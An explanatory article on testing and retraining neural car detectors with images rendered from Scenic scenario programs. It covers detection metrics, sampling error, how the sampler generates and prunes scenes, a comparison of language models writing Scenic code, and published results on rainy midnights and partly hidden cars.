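# Testing car detectors and other vision networks with scenes generated from scenario programs

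## Car detectors, rendered images and how detection is scored

Car detectors are neural networks that take in a camera image and draw a labelled box around each vehicle. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use these boxes when they brake or steer, so missing a car can be dangerous. Developers train a detector on a large set of labelled photographs and then test it on others. These photographs contain only what the cameras happened to capture, so they include few rainy midnight scenes and few cars half hidden behind other cars. A detector can score well on the whole test set and still fail on most of the images that show these conditions.

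One remedy is to generate the missing images. A tester writes a scenario program, a short text file that describes a kind of traffic scene. Software randomly generates many specific scenes from the program, and a simulator (a research tool such as CARLA, or a video game such as Grand Theft Auto V) turns each scene into an image. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a programming language for writing such programs and use it to test, debug and retrain a car detector. They have also applied it to an aircraft navigation system from Boeing.

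### What a detector takes in and puts out

The detector in that work is SqueezeDet, a small network designed to run in cars, where computing power and energy are limited (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2016, *SqueezeDet*). It appears repeatedly in the early studies, including *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019).

SqueezeDet takes an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Fremont and colleagues used images of 1248 by 384 pixels, or about 1.4 million numbers each. SqueezeDet is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides a set of small filters across the whole grid, and each filter responds to some local pattern. Early layers detect edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The layers produce a much coarser grid, the feature map, in which each cell summarises one region of the image.

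The last layer turns this map into boxes. At each cell, it starts from a handful of template boxes with preset shapes, some wide and some tall. For each template, it computes four numbers that shift and stretch the template into a predicted box, one probability for each class (car, pedestrian, cyclist), and a confidence score. Wu and colleagues define the confidence score as the probability that the box contains an object multiplied by the overlap between the predicted box and the true one. A low score can therefore mean that the box contains no object or that it fits the object poorly.

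This procedure yields tens of thousands of candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them worthless. SqueezeDet keeps those with the highest confidence and then removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression, which discards the lower-scoring box when two overlap heavily. It outputs the remaining boxes, each with a class and a score. All of this takes a single pass through the network, and Wu and colleagues measured a speed of 57 images per second.

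Detectors in common use in 2025 and 2026 include the YOLO family, transformer-based designs such as RF-DETR and D-FINE, and the older Faster R-CNN, which serves as a reference point. *ContextShift* (2026) uses one of each as representative. The YOLO and transformer families are starting to overlap. The survey *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, revised September 2026) covers YOLO models up to YOLO27, whose small versions are convolutional and whose larger ones use a transformer to produce the boxes. All of these detectors output boxes, classes and confidence scores, so the same scoring rules apply to them.

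### Overlap, precision and recall

A predicted box almost never coincides with the true box to the pixel, so testers need a rule for when it is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Fremont and colleagues count a prediction as a detection if its IoU with a true box exceeds 0.5, a common but not universal threshold. *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the rulebook of the KITTI benchmark for road images, requires an overlap of 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists.

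Next comes the matching of boxes to cars. Asad, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection*, spell out a standard procedure (their objects are apples, but nothing in it depends on that). Go through the predicted boxes from the highest confidence to the lowest and compare each with the best true box that is still free. If the overlap reaches the threshold, the prediction is a true positive (TP) and that true box is taken. If not, it is a false positive (FP). Every true box left over at the end is a false negative (FN), an object that the detector missed. Three quantities follow:

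- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of predicted boxes that match a real object.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector finds.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low whenever either of them is low.

In an invented example, an image shows three cars, A, B and C, and a detector draws four boxes. The true boxes of A and B are both 100 pixels wide and 50 high. The predicted box for A is the right size but 20 pixels too far to the right. It shares 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels with the true box, and together the two cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000 = 0.67. The predicted box for B is also the right size but is off by 40 pixels horizontally, which gives an IoU of 3,000 / 7,000 = 0.43. Car C has two predicted boxes because non-maximum suppression failed to remove a duplicate.

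| Predicted box | Confidence | Best overlap | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 with car C | true positive |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 with car A | true positive |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 with car C | false positive (car C is already taken) |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.43 with car B | false positive |

Car B has no match, so it is a false negative. With two true positives, two false positives and one false negative, precision is 2/4 = 50%, recall is 2/3 = 67% and F1 is 57%. The misplaced box on B counts as two errors, a wrong box and a missed car. Under the KITTI rule for cars, box 2 also fails, and the same output scores 25% precision and 33% recall.

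The confidence threshold matters just as much. If the tester discards all boxes with a confidence below 0.7, only boxes 1 and 2 remain, and precision rises to 100% while recall stays at 67%. On real data, lowering the threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. When Asad and colleagues accepted every box with a confidence of at least 0.05, one of their detectors found 97% of the apples, but only 22% of its boxes were correct. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used. Another metric, average precision (AP), summarises precision and recall over the whole range of thresholds. Despite its name, it is not the average of the precision on each image.

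Papers also differ in how they combine scores for single images into a score for a test set. Fremont and colleagues compute precision and recall per image and average over the images, so an image with one car weighs as much as an image with four. Suppose that a second invented image shows one car and the detector draws one correct box. The mean of the two images' precisions is (50% + 100%) / 2 = 75%, whereas pooling all five boxes gives 3/5 = 60%. Kim and colleagues instead count an image as correct if its F1 is above 0.8 and incorrect otherwise. This rule is stricter for images with few cars than for crowded ones. With no false boxes, missing one car out of two gives an F1 of 67%, so the image counts as incorrect, while missing one out of four gives 86%, so it counts as correct.

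### Sampling error

Any such percentage is an estimate, and another 200 images of the same kind would have given a slightly different one. If each image simply passes or fails, the standard error of the pass rate p on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a pass rate of 85% on 200 images, that is 2.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 5 points either way. Four times as many images would halve the margin. For a comparison between two separate sets of 200, such as one at noon and one at midnight, the margin on the difference is about 7 points, so a smaller gap may well be due to chance. Where the score is an average of per-image values, as with precision, the standard error is √(S²/n), where S² is the variance of those values. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a paper on language models whose statistics also apply here, advises against using this formula with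 fewer than a few hundred data points. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends the bootstrap, which needs no formula. It draws 200 images at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. After 1,000 rounds, the range that holds the middle 95% of the results gives the margin. All of these methods assume that the images are independent. Successive frames of a video are not, which is why *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents, treats its 71 test videos as the sample instead of the far more numerous frames.

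### Why testers render their images

The most obvious reason to use rendered images is that they are easier to label. Someone has to draw the boxes on a photograph by hand, which takes time and introduces mistakes, whereas a simulator has placed every car itself and can output the exact boxes with the image. Fremont and colleagues add that some situations, such as car accidents, are difficult or impossible to photograph in quantity because they are rare or dangerous. Collecting enough real-world data is even harder when testing whole vehicles. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that an automated car would have to drive hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that its fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require new evidence.

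A third advantage of simulation is that the tester can change one thing at a time, which probably matters more than the other two for finding out why a detector fails. Photographs taken by day and by night differ in many ways besides the light, including the traffic and the parked cars. If a detector does worse on the night photographs, darkness may or may not be the reason. In a simulator, the tester can keep every car in place and change only the time of day, or keep the time fixed and change one car from white to black.

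The simulator limits this control. Grand Theft Auto V was not made to produce test data, and it put pedestrians close to the camera in scenes whose program contained none. Kim and colleagues could not remove these pedestrians, the game supplied no data about them, and the detector often mistook them for cars. Kim and colleagues suspect that this affected one of their results.

### Scenes, scenarios and pixels

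A scene is one concrete arrangement of objects, camera, light and weather at a single moment. Definitions of "scenario" vary. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (Steimle, Menzel and Maurer, 2021) follows an established definition of a scenario as a sequence of scenes that begins with an initial scene and covers a certain amount of time. Fremont and colleagues define a scenario as a probability distribution over scenes, and add the behaviour of the moving objects when time matters. "One car half hidden behind another" is a scenario in their sense because it fits many scenes and makes some more likely than others. A detector like SqueezeDet processes one image at a time, so testing it usually requires only a distribution over still scenes.

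*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) sorts driving scenarios into three levels of abstraction. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, a logical scenario gives each parameter a range and, where possible, a distribution, and a concrete scenario fixes every value. A scenario program is close to a logical scenario, and each scene drawn from it is the still-image counterpart of a concrete scenario.

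These parameters are scene features, properties that a person would name. For Grand Theft Auto V, Kim and colleagues list the weather (14 types), the time of day, and the model, colour, heading and position of each car. This description is far shorter than the million or more numbers in the image. When a failure depends on scene features, a developer can describe it in words, for instance that the detector tends to miss cars of a certain model.

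Another line of research changes the pixels directly. Someone with access to a network can compute changes to an image's pixels that are too slight for a person to notice but together make the network miss a car or report one that does not exist. The altered image is called an adversarial example. These changes leave the scene as it was and are very unlikely to arise by accident, so they are mainly relevant to deliberate attacks. Moving a car or turning day into night changes many pixels by a large amount, but the result is still a street scene that a camera might record with no attacker involved. When a car moves, its true box moves with it, and the simulator updates the label. A network that withstands one kind of change may not withstand the other.

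### The sim-to-real gap

Testing a detector on rendered images is useful only if it behaves much as it would on photographs. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behaviour on simulated data and its behaviour on real data from the same situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any difference between a simulated thing and its real counterpart, including in how an image looks or how a vehicle handles. They describe two ways the gap can spoil a test. If the simulation is easier than reality, the test misses failures that would occur on the road and creates false confidence. If the simulator introduces unrealistic features, the test raises false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that the real system does not have.

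How good a simulator has to be depends on the part of the car under test. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study across several companies, said that a simulator adequate for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, where materials, reflections and sensor behaviour all affect the outcome. Detectors are therefore among the harder things to test in simulation. However, visible flaws are a poor guide to the size of the problem. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare a real camera image with a similar simulated one and mark differences in the road markings, the vehicle model and the general appearance, but they caution that the effect of such differences on a test verdict needs separate investigation.

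## How a short scenario program becomes thousands of labelled images

Scenic resembles Python, with extra vocabulary for where objects are and which way they face. A program names the objects in a scene and fixes only what the tester cares about. The sampler, which generates the scenes, picks everything else at random each time.

### A camera car and one other car

The smallest useful program has three lines:

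```
from scenic.simulators.gta.model import *
ego = Car
Car
```

Line 1 loads the world model, a library with everything specific to Grand Theft Auto V, including its roads and the class `Car`. The language itself contains only general geometry. Line 2 creates a car and gives it the special name `ego`. Every image shows the view from a camera on the ego car. Line 3 creates a second car, which needs no name because nothing else in the program refers to it.

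The program does not give a position for either car. Both take their values from the defaults of the `Car` class, which Fremont and colleagues set as follows:

| Property | Default |
|---|---|
| position | a uniformly random point on the road |
| heading | the direction of traffic at that point, plus `roadDeviation` |
| `roadDeviation` | 0 degrees |
| model | one of 13 car models, all equally likely |
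| width and length | those of the model |
| colour | random, following real-world statistics on car colours |
| field of view | 80 degrees wide, 30 metres deep |

The direction of traffic is a vector field, which assigns a direction to every point of the road, so a car on a bend faces along the bend without any instruction from the tester. "Uniformly random" means that every square metre of road is equally likely to be chosen for a car, so wide roads receive more cars than narrow ones. Uniform placement is a convenient starting point, but it does not model real traffic.

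### Ranges and relative placement

To put the second car somewhere in particular, the tester adds a specifier, a phrase that sets one or more properties:

```
Car offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
```

This car is up to 10 metres to the left or right of the ego car and 20 to 40 metres ahead of it. `Range` makes every value in the interval equally likely. Other built-in distributions include the normal distribution and weighted lists. The heading keeps its default, so the car still faces along the road.

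Angles need a reference direction. If the tester adds `facing Range(-5, 5) deg`, the car faces within 5 degrees of north, whichever way the road runs. Adding `relative to roadDirection` makes the angle relative to the road's direction instead, and `relative to ego` makes it relative to the camera car's heading.

Specifiers can depend on one another. In `Car left of spot by 0.5, with model BUS`, the nearest side of the bus is half a metre from the spot, but Scenic stores the position of the bus's centre. That position therefore depends on the bus's width, which depends on the model. The centre is 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75 metres from the spot for a bus 2.5 metres wide, and 1.4 metres for a car 1.8 metres wide. The tester can write the specifiers in any order because Scenic works out which to evaluate first, and it reports an error if the dependencies are circular.

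With a few such phrases, a program can describe a badly parked car:

```
ego = Car
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
Car left of spot by 0.5, facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
```

The second line picks a random point on the part of the kerb within the camera's view and gives it the direction of the road. The third line picks an angle between 10 and 20 degrees and makes it positive or negative, so the car may point towards the kerb or away from it. `Range(-20, 20)` would not work because it would include cars parked almost straight.

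### Requirements and noise

Two cars never occupy the same space in the output, even though none of these programs includes a rule against it, because Scenic applies three requirements by default: every object must lie inside the permitted area, no two objects may intersect, and every object must be visible from the ego car. The tester can switch off the second and third for individual objects.

These defaults can change the range of values a program actually produces. The `Car` class limits the ego car's view to 30 metres, so the sampler should discard any scene in which the second car lies wholly beyond that distance. The program above that places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead should therefore produce hardly any cars whose centres are more than about 32 metres away, unless the tester raises the limit.

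A tester adds further conditions with `require`:

```
ego = Car
other = Car with viewAngle 30 deg, offset by (Range(-10, 10), Range(20, 40))
require other can see ego
```

The second car now has a field of view only 30 degrees wide, and the ego car must fall inside it, so the second car must point within 15 degrees of the camera. Since it also faces along the road, it is an oncoming car. The Scenic tutorial points out that without `require`, the tester would have to work out in advance every place on the map where an oncoming car could be 20 to 40 metres ahead.

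The `can see` test checks whether any part of the object's outline on the ground falls within a certain distance and angle. It does not account for anything blocking the view, so a car entirely hidden behind a lorry still counts as visible.

A soft requirement only has to hold some of the time. For example, `require[0.5] other can see ego` is meant to ensure that the condition holds with probability at least 0.5. Fremont and colleagues define it as an ordinary requirement that applies with probability 0.5 and otherwise does nothing. If 10% of random draws meet the condition, it holds in every scene where the requirement applies, which is half of them, and in 10% of the rest, for a total of 55%.

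This calculation assumes that the sampler decides once per scene whether the requirement applies and keeps that decision when it redraws. Under the paper's formal definition, however, the sampler discards every failed run, including its decision about the requirement, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Out of 100 runs, the requirement then applies in 50, of which 5 survive. The other 50 all survive, and 5 of them meet the condition by chance. So 10 of the 55 surviving scenes, or 18%, meet the condition, well short of the intended minimum. A tester who needs a certain share of scenes to meet a condition should count them in the finished set.

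The last basic statement is `mutate`, which adds random noise to an otherwise finished scene. `mutate taxi` shifts the taxi by a normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation of 1 metre along each axis, and turns it by an amount with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. `mutate taxi by 2` doubles both standard deviations. The sampler adds the noise before it checks the requirements, so a shifted taxi cannot end up inside another car. A tester can use `mutate` to generate any number of close variants of a single recorded scene.

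### A program for half-hidden cars

One car partly hidden behind another is an obvious hard case for a detector. Fremont and colleagues generate it with a program equivalent to this one (the variables are renamed and the import line is left out):

```
1  tilt = Range(-10, 10) deg
2  ego = Car with roadDeviation tilt
3  front = Car visible,
4      with roadDeviation resample(tilt)
5  shift = Range(1.25, 2.75) * Uniform(1.0, -1.0)
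6  Car beyond front by (shift, Range(4, 10)),
7      with roadDeviation resample(tilt)
```

Line 1 picks a random angle of up to 10 degrees in either direction, and line 2 turns the ego car away from the road direction by that angle.

Lines 3 and 4 create the front car, `front`, somewhere in the ego car's view. `resample` gives this car its own angle by drawing again from the same distribution. A variable in Scenic holds a single value per scene, so if line 4 used `tilt` without `resample`, both cars would always deviate from the road by the same angle.

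Line 5 picks a sideways distance between 1.25 and 2.75 metres and then a side. Line 6 creates the rear car. The phrase `beyond front by` measures from the front car along the camera's line of sight, so the rear car is 4 to 10 metres farther from the camera and a little to one side, whichever way the road runs. Line 7 gives the rear car an angle of its own.

The program never mentions occlusion, so it is worth checking how much of it these numbers produce. As a simplified case, treat each car as a flat board 2 metres wide that faces the camera, with the front car straight ahead. The front board hides a strip behind it that widens with distance. If the front car is 10 metres away and the rear car 15, the strip reaches 1 × 15/10 = 1.5 metres to either side. A rear car whose centre is 1.5 metres to the side stretches from 0.5 to 2.5 metres, so half of it is hidden. Other values that the program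 allows give quite different results:

| Distance to front car | Extra distance to rear car | Sideways offset | Strip reaches | Rear car spans | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.5–2.5 m | 50% |
| 10 m | 4 m | 2.75 m | 1.4 m | 1.75–3.75 m | 0% |
| 6 m | 10 m | 1.25 m | 2.7 m | 0.25–2.25 m | 100% |

Real cars have length and stand at an angle, which changes the exact shares, but the program still makes partial occlusion common without guaranteeing it. Because `can see` ignores obstacles, the program also keeps scenes in which the rear car is completely hidden from the camera. Fremont and colleagues measured the overlap between the two cars' boxes and found it much higher on average than in images from a program that places two cars freely. A tester who needs some overlap in every image can measure it in each one and discard those with too little.

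### Drawing, checking and redrawing

To generate a scene, the sampler repeats four steps:

1. It draws a value for every random quantity, in an order that respects the dependencies (first the model, then the width, then the position).
2. It adds noise to any object that has a `mutate` statement.
3. It checks the default requirements and the tester's own.
4. If any requirement fails, it throws the whole draw away and starts again. Otherwise it outputs the scene.

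This method is called rejection sampling. Its advantage is that it samples from exactly the distribution the program defines, which is the distribution of the original random choices given that the requirements are met. For example, if a program draws `x` uniformly between 0 and 1 and requires `x > 0.5`, the accepted values are uniform between 0.5 and 1.

A requirement on one object can also change the distribution of another. The oncoming-car program, as written, places the ego car uniformly over all roads. But an isolated one-way street can't have an oncoming car, so the sampler discards every draw that puts the ego car there, and the finished images contain no such streets. Checking which scenes a test set covers therefore requires looking at the scenes themselves as well as the ranges in the program.

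The computing time the method needs depends on how often a draw is valid. If a share p of all draws is valid, the sampler needs 1/p draws per scene on average. With one valid draw in 300, half of the scenes need no more than about 208 draws, but one in twenty needs about 900 or more. The average is 300, so a set of 1,000 images takes about 300,000 draws.

Discarding failed draws takes little computation because each draw consists only of numbers, and the simulator renders an image only after a scene has passed every check. Fremont and colleagues report that all the reasonable programs they tried needed at most several hundred draws per scene, which took a few seconds. At three seconds each, 1,000 scenes take 50 minutes. They do not claim that this holds for every program. If a program's requirements contradict each other, no draw can succeed, and the sampler would run forever if the software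 did not cap the number of attempts.

The program's wording also affects how much computation it takes to generate a scene. By default, the second car in the three-line program can be anywhere on the map, and nearly all of those places are out of the camera's view. `Car visible` describes the same scenes, since the car must already be visible, but it limits the sampler to positions in the ego car's field of view.

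### Pruning

Before it draws samples, Scenic tries to prune regions where no draw could succeed. Suppose again that one draw in 300 is valid, so there are 299 invalid draws for each valid one. If pruning removes two thirds of the invalid space, about 100 of those 299 remain, and the average number of draws needed for a valid scene falls from 300 to about 101. Similarly, Fremont and colleagues found that pruning could reduce the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

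The simplest kind of pruning uses containment. If a car is 2 metres wide and must lie entirely on the road, its centre must be at least 1 metre from either edge. On a road 8 metres wide, this leaves a strip 6 metres wide, so Scenic shrinks the region by a quarter and draws the car's position from what is left.

Scenic can prune by orientation when a program limits both the distance between two objects and the angle between their headings. The map consists of polygons, each with a single direction of traffic. In the oncoming-car program, the second car is at most √(10² + 40²) ≈ 41 metres from the ego car and must face roughly the opposite way. For each polygon, Scenic finds all polygons whose traffic direction differs from it by an angle the program allows, and keeps only the part of the first polygon that lies within 41 metres of one of them. This removes isolated one-way streets before sampling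 begins.

Pruning by size works in a similar way for groups of cars. One example program creates three lanes of dense traffic, with 3.5 metres between neighbouring lanes. A group like that does not fit into a narrow polygon, so if one of its cars is in such a polygon, another must be in a different polygon nearby. Scenic therefore keeps only the parts of a narrow polygon that are close enough to another polygon.

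Pruning does not change the distribution, because it removes only positions that the sampler would have rejected whatever values the other quantities took. Let R be the original region, V its valid part and R′ the pruned region, which still contains all of V. If the sampler draws uniformly from R and keeps only points in V, a part A of V has probability area(A)/area(V). Drawing uniformly from R′ gives the same probability, since the size of the region cancels out, but fewer draws are rejected.

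To find these regions, Scenic has to analyse the program's structure before running it. It therefore doesn't let an `if` branch depend on a random value, except in the code that controls moving objects. This ensures that every scene generated from the program has the same objects and the same relations between them.

### From scene to labelled image

A finished scene is a list of values: a position, heading, model and colour for each car, plus global settings such as the time and the weather. Connecting Scenic to a new simulator requires a world model, which describes the map and the available objects, and an interface that translates the list of values into the simulator's format. Scenic also has a general driving library that lets the same program run in several simulators, including CARLA.

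Grand Theft Auto V was a difficult case because its code is closed and it has no format for describing scenes. Fremont and colleagues wrote a plugin that calls the game's internal functions to create the cars, place the camera and set the time and weather. A program specifies the time and weather with lines such as `param time = 0 * 60` (midnight, in minutes) and `param weather = 'RAIN'`. If the program doesn't specify the weather, the sampler picks one of the game's 14 weather types, with rain less likely than sunshine.

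The game also has no usable road map, so Fremont and colleagues built one from an overhead picture of the game world. They converted the picture to black and white so that the roads stood out, and found the kerbs with edge detection. To estimate the direction of traffic, they matched each point on a kerb with the nearest point on the opposite kerb and assumed that cars travel at right angles to the line between them. Errors in the resulting map put cars on pavements or central reservations in some scenes, and the researchers removed those images by hand. The program does not include this manual step, so it does not fully define the image set. A simulator that supplies its own map makes the step unnecessary.

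The labels come from the same list of values as the image. Fremont and colleagues do not explain how they compute the boxes, but the usual method starts with the positions of the camera and the eight corners of a 3D box around each car. A corner that is X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres ahead appears f × X/Z pixels to the side of the image's centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. The same rule gives the corner's vertical position. The label is the smallest upright rectangle around all eight projected corners. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the back of a car that is 1.8 metres wide, 1.5 metres high and 20 metres away measures 90 by 75 pixels in the image.

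These labels are exact, but test results on overlapping cars depend on the labelling rule as well as on the detector. A projected box covers the whole car, including any part hidden behind another car. If the left half of a car is hidden and a detector draws a tight box around the right half, the predicted box covers half of the true box and nothing else, so the IoU is 0.5. A correct detection must exceed the threshold of 0.5, so the car counts as missed. Some simulators can report which object each pixel belongs to, and if the label were a box around the car's visible pixels, the same prediction would be correct. A wholly hidden car is a worse problem, because no detector could find its projected box from the image.

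### What the program does not control

Scenic can vary any setting that the simulator makes available, but nothing else. In Grand Theft Auto V, it can change a car model's overall colour but not its shape. The game controls how road surfaces, reflections, shadows and raindrops look. It also controls camera flaws, such as lens blur, sensor noise or dirt on the glass, unless the tester adds them to the images afterwards. Objects that the game inserts itself, such as the stray pedestrians mentioned earlier, do not appear in the list of values. A thousand scenes from one program may therefore vary widely in the positions of the cars but still share the same 13 car bodies and artificial look.

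The version of Scenic used in these studies is also essentially two-dimensional. An object is a rectangle on a flat map, and its heading is a single angle. Fremont and colleagues left three-dimensional scenes to future work. Scenic 3 has since added them, along with a visibility check that accounts for objects blocking the view.

### Programs written by language models

Even a seven-line program requires some knowledge of Scenic, and several groups have tried to have language models write the code from a plain description. The results depend heavily on what counts as success. A weak test is whether the program compiles, which requires only valid syntax, so even a file of comments passes. A stricter test is whether the program produces a valid simulation, and stricter still is whether the simulation matches the description.

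The survey of earlier work in *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) shows how far apart the first two measures can be. ScenicNL turns reports filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles into programs, and its developers reported correct syntax in 90% of cases. In a separate study of 100 crash descriptions, only 9% of programs compiled when the model received just the task, compared with 90% when it also received worked examples and step-by-step instructions. A small model with extra training on Scenic code reached 99.9%, but only 58.7% of its programs produced a valid simulation.

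Bauerfeind and colleagues compared 13 language models. They collected 146 Scenic programs with matching descriptions and set aside 30 for testing, ten each of easy, medium and hard. A panel of 11 researchers with automotive experience, five of whom had used Scenic before, reviewed the output of five of the models. For each description, the panel saw a reference simulation with its code, then a video and the code for every simulation the models had successfully produced.

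| Model | Valid simulations out of 30 | Rank in the panel's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5Coder, 14 billion parameters | 23 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5Coder, 1.5 billion parameters | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 4 |

Counting working programs is not enough to judge a model. The smallest model produced more valid simulations than GPT-4o, but it often left out key elements of the description or added unrequested ones, and the panel ranked it last. GPT-4o scored best, with 52.8 points out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. The five models together earned 67% of the possible points on easy descriptions, 47% on medium ones and 24% on hard ones. Much of the difficulty comes from moving traffic with custom behaviours for several vehicles, which a test on still images does not need. The figure for easy descriptions is therefore probably the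 most relevant one for testing a detector. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones probably do better.

Expert panels are slow, so Bauerfeind and colleagues also looked for an automatic substitute. Of the text-based measures they tried, edit similarity agreed best with the panel. It counts the single-character changes needed to turn the generated program into the reference, divides by the length of the longer program and subtracts the result from 1. Combining it with the compilation result improved the ranking of models further. Edit similarity can still mislead, because two programs can describe the same scenes in different words, and changing one character can turn a range of 4 to 10 metres into 4 to 90 metres.

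A video is also weak evidence that a program is correct, because it shows only one of the scenes the program can produce. A program with the wrong range of values can easily produce a first scene that looks right. Before using a generated program to test a detector, it makes sense to draw a few hundred scenes, which takes minutes, and check their distances, angles and overlaps against the request.

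## Weather, darkness and overlapping cars: testing and retraining one detector

A tester can use a scenario program to measure how well a detector performs under a particular condition, or to produce training images of that condition. Fremont and colleagues did both with SqueezeDet, testing it on images of rainy nights and retraining it on images of partly hidden cars.

### Sunny noons and rainy midnights

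They started with four general programs, which place one, two, three or four cars in the camera's view, each facing within 10 degrees of the road's direction. All other properties keep their defaults, which make every hour of the day equally likely. They rendered 1,000 images from each program and trained SqueezeDet on all 4,000. Another 50 images from each program made up a general test set of 200.

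Two extra lines then specialised each program by setting the time and weather, either to noon with a cloudless sky or to midnight with rain.

| Test set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| General | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rainy | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Fremont and colleagues do not give the size of the noon and midnight sets, so any margin rests on an assumption. Suppose that each has 200 images, like the general set. The standard error of precision or recall, averaged over images, is at most that of a pass rate with the same value. The pass-rate formula therefore gives a safe upper limit, and the 95% margins on the differences come out as follows (all in percentage points):

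| Comparison | Gap in precision | Margin | Gap in recall | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon minus midnight | 12.9 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| General minus midnight | 10.3 | 8.1 | −0.2 | 5.1 |
| Noon minus general | 2.6 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

Only the drop in precision at midnight exceeds its margin of error. The gap between noon and midnight would exceed its margin even with 75 images in each set, so the conclusion does not depend much on the assumed set size. The differences in recall could all be due to chance, as could the small advantage of sunny noons over general scenes.

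The detector finds about as many cars on rainy nights as on sunny days but draws more false boxes. In an average image, about one box in seven is wrong at noon and more than one in four at midnight. Misplaced boxes around real cars would have lowered recall too, so most of the extra errors are probably duplicates or boxes around things that are not cars. A vehicle that brakes when its detector reports an obstacle would therefore brake needlessly more often. A higher confidence threshold might remove many of these boxes, if the network gave them low confidence scores.

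The hour and the weather changed together, so the low scores can't be attributed to either one alone. Two more test sets, one of clear midnights and one of rainy noons, would separate their effects, and each requires changing only one line of the program. If the detector scored as badly on clear midnights as on rainy ones, darkness would be the likely cause. If it scored badly only on rainy midnights, the cause might be something like headlights reflected in a wet road. Rendering the same 200 arrangements of cars under all four conditions would also shrink the margins of error, because differences between the arrangements would largely cancel out.

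Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set may contain too few rainy nights, since their default settings make rain less likely than sunshine. A rough count supports this: one twelfth of the training images are set within an hour of midnight, and even if all 14 weather types were equally likely, one fourteenth of those would show rain, or about 24 images out of 4,000. But rainy nights may also be harder for any detector, however many it has seen. Retraining with more of them would show which explanation is right, but Fremont and colleagues ran their retraining experiment on a different hard case, cars that overlap in the image.

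### Replacing one training image in twenty

This time they started with an existing training set instead of their own images. Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) had built this large set from Grand Theft Auto V in *Driving in the Matrix*, and networks trained on it were known to detect cars in real photographs. The game's AI drove around while a plugin recorded the scene once per second, in up to five kinds of weather for each recorded moment. Nobody chose the scenes, so the set contains whatever traffic the game produced.

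Fremont and colleagues drew 5,000 of these "Matrix" images at random for training and 200 for testing. They then replaced 5% of the training images (250) with images from the program for half-hidden cars, and rendered another 200 from the same program as a second test set. Because the total stayed at 5,000, any improvement had to come from the kind of images, not their number. Each network trained for 5,000 iterations. Because scores vary from one iteration to the next, the researchers saved ten versions of each network near the end and kept the one with the highest sum of precision and recall. They averaged the results over eight training runs, each with a different random selection of images replaced. Fremont (2019) also reports average precision (AP) in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Improvisation*. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

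| Test images | Measure | Matrix images only | 5% replaced | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping cars | precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 | +6.1 | 5.4 |
| Overlapping cars | recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 | +1.6 | 3.6 |
| Overlapping cars | AP | 61.7 ± 2.2 | 65.8 ± 1.2 | +4.1 | 2.0 |
| Matrix | precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | +0.2 | 3.4 |
| Matrix | recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
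| Matrix | AP | 36.1 ± 1.1 | 36.0 ± 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

Before the replacement, precision was 10 points lower on the images of overlapping cars than on Matrix images, even though the Matrix set contains many overlapping cars. Recall was much higher on the images of overlapping cars, presumably because each shows exactly two cars, while a Matrix image can show many.

The margins depend on what the ± means, which Fremont and colleagues do not define. It could be the standard deviation of the eight runs, which measures how far a single run typically lies from the average, or the standard error of the average, which is smaller by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The standard deviation is more likely. If 6.1 were a standard error, the standard deviation would be 17 points, and repeatedly training the same network on the same images would regularly give precisions as far apart as 45% and 80%.

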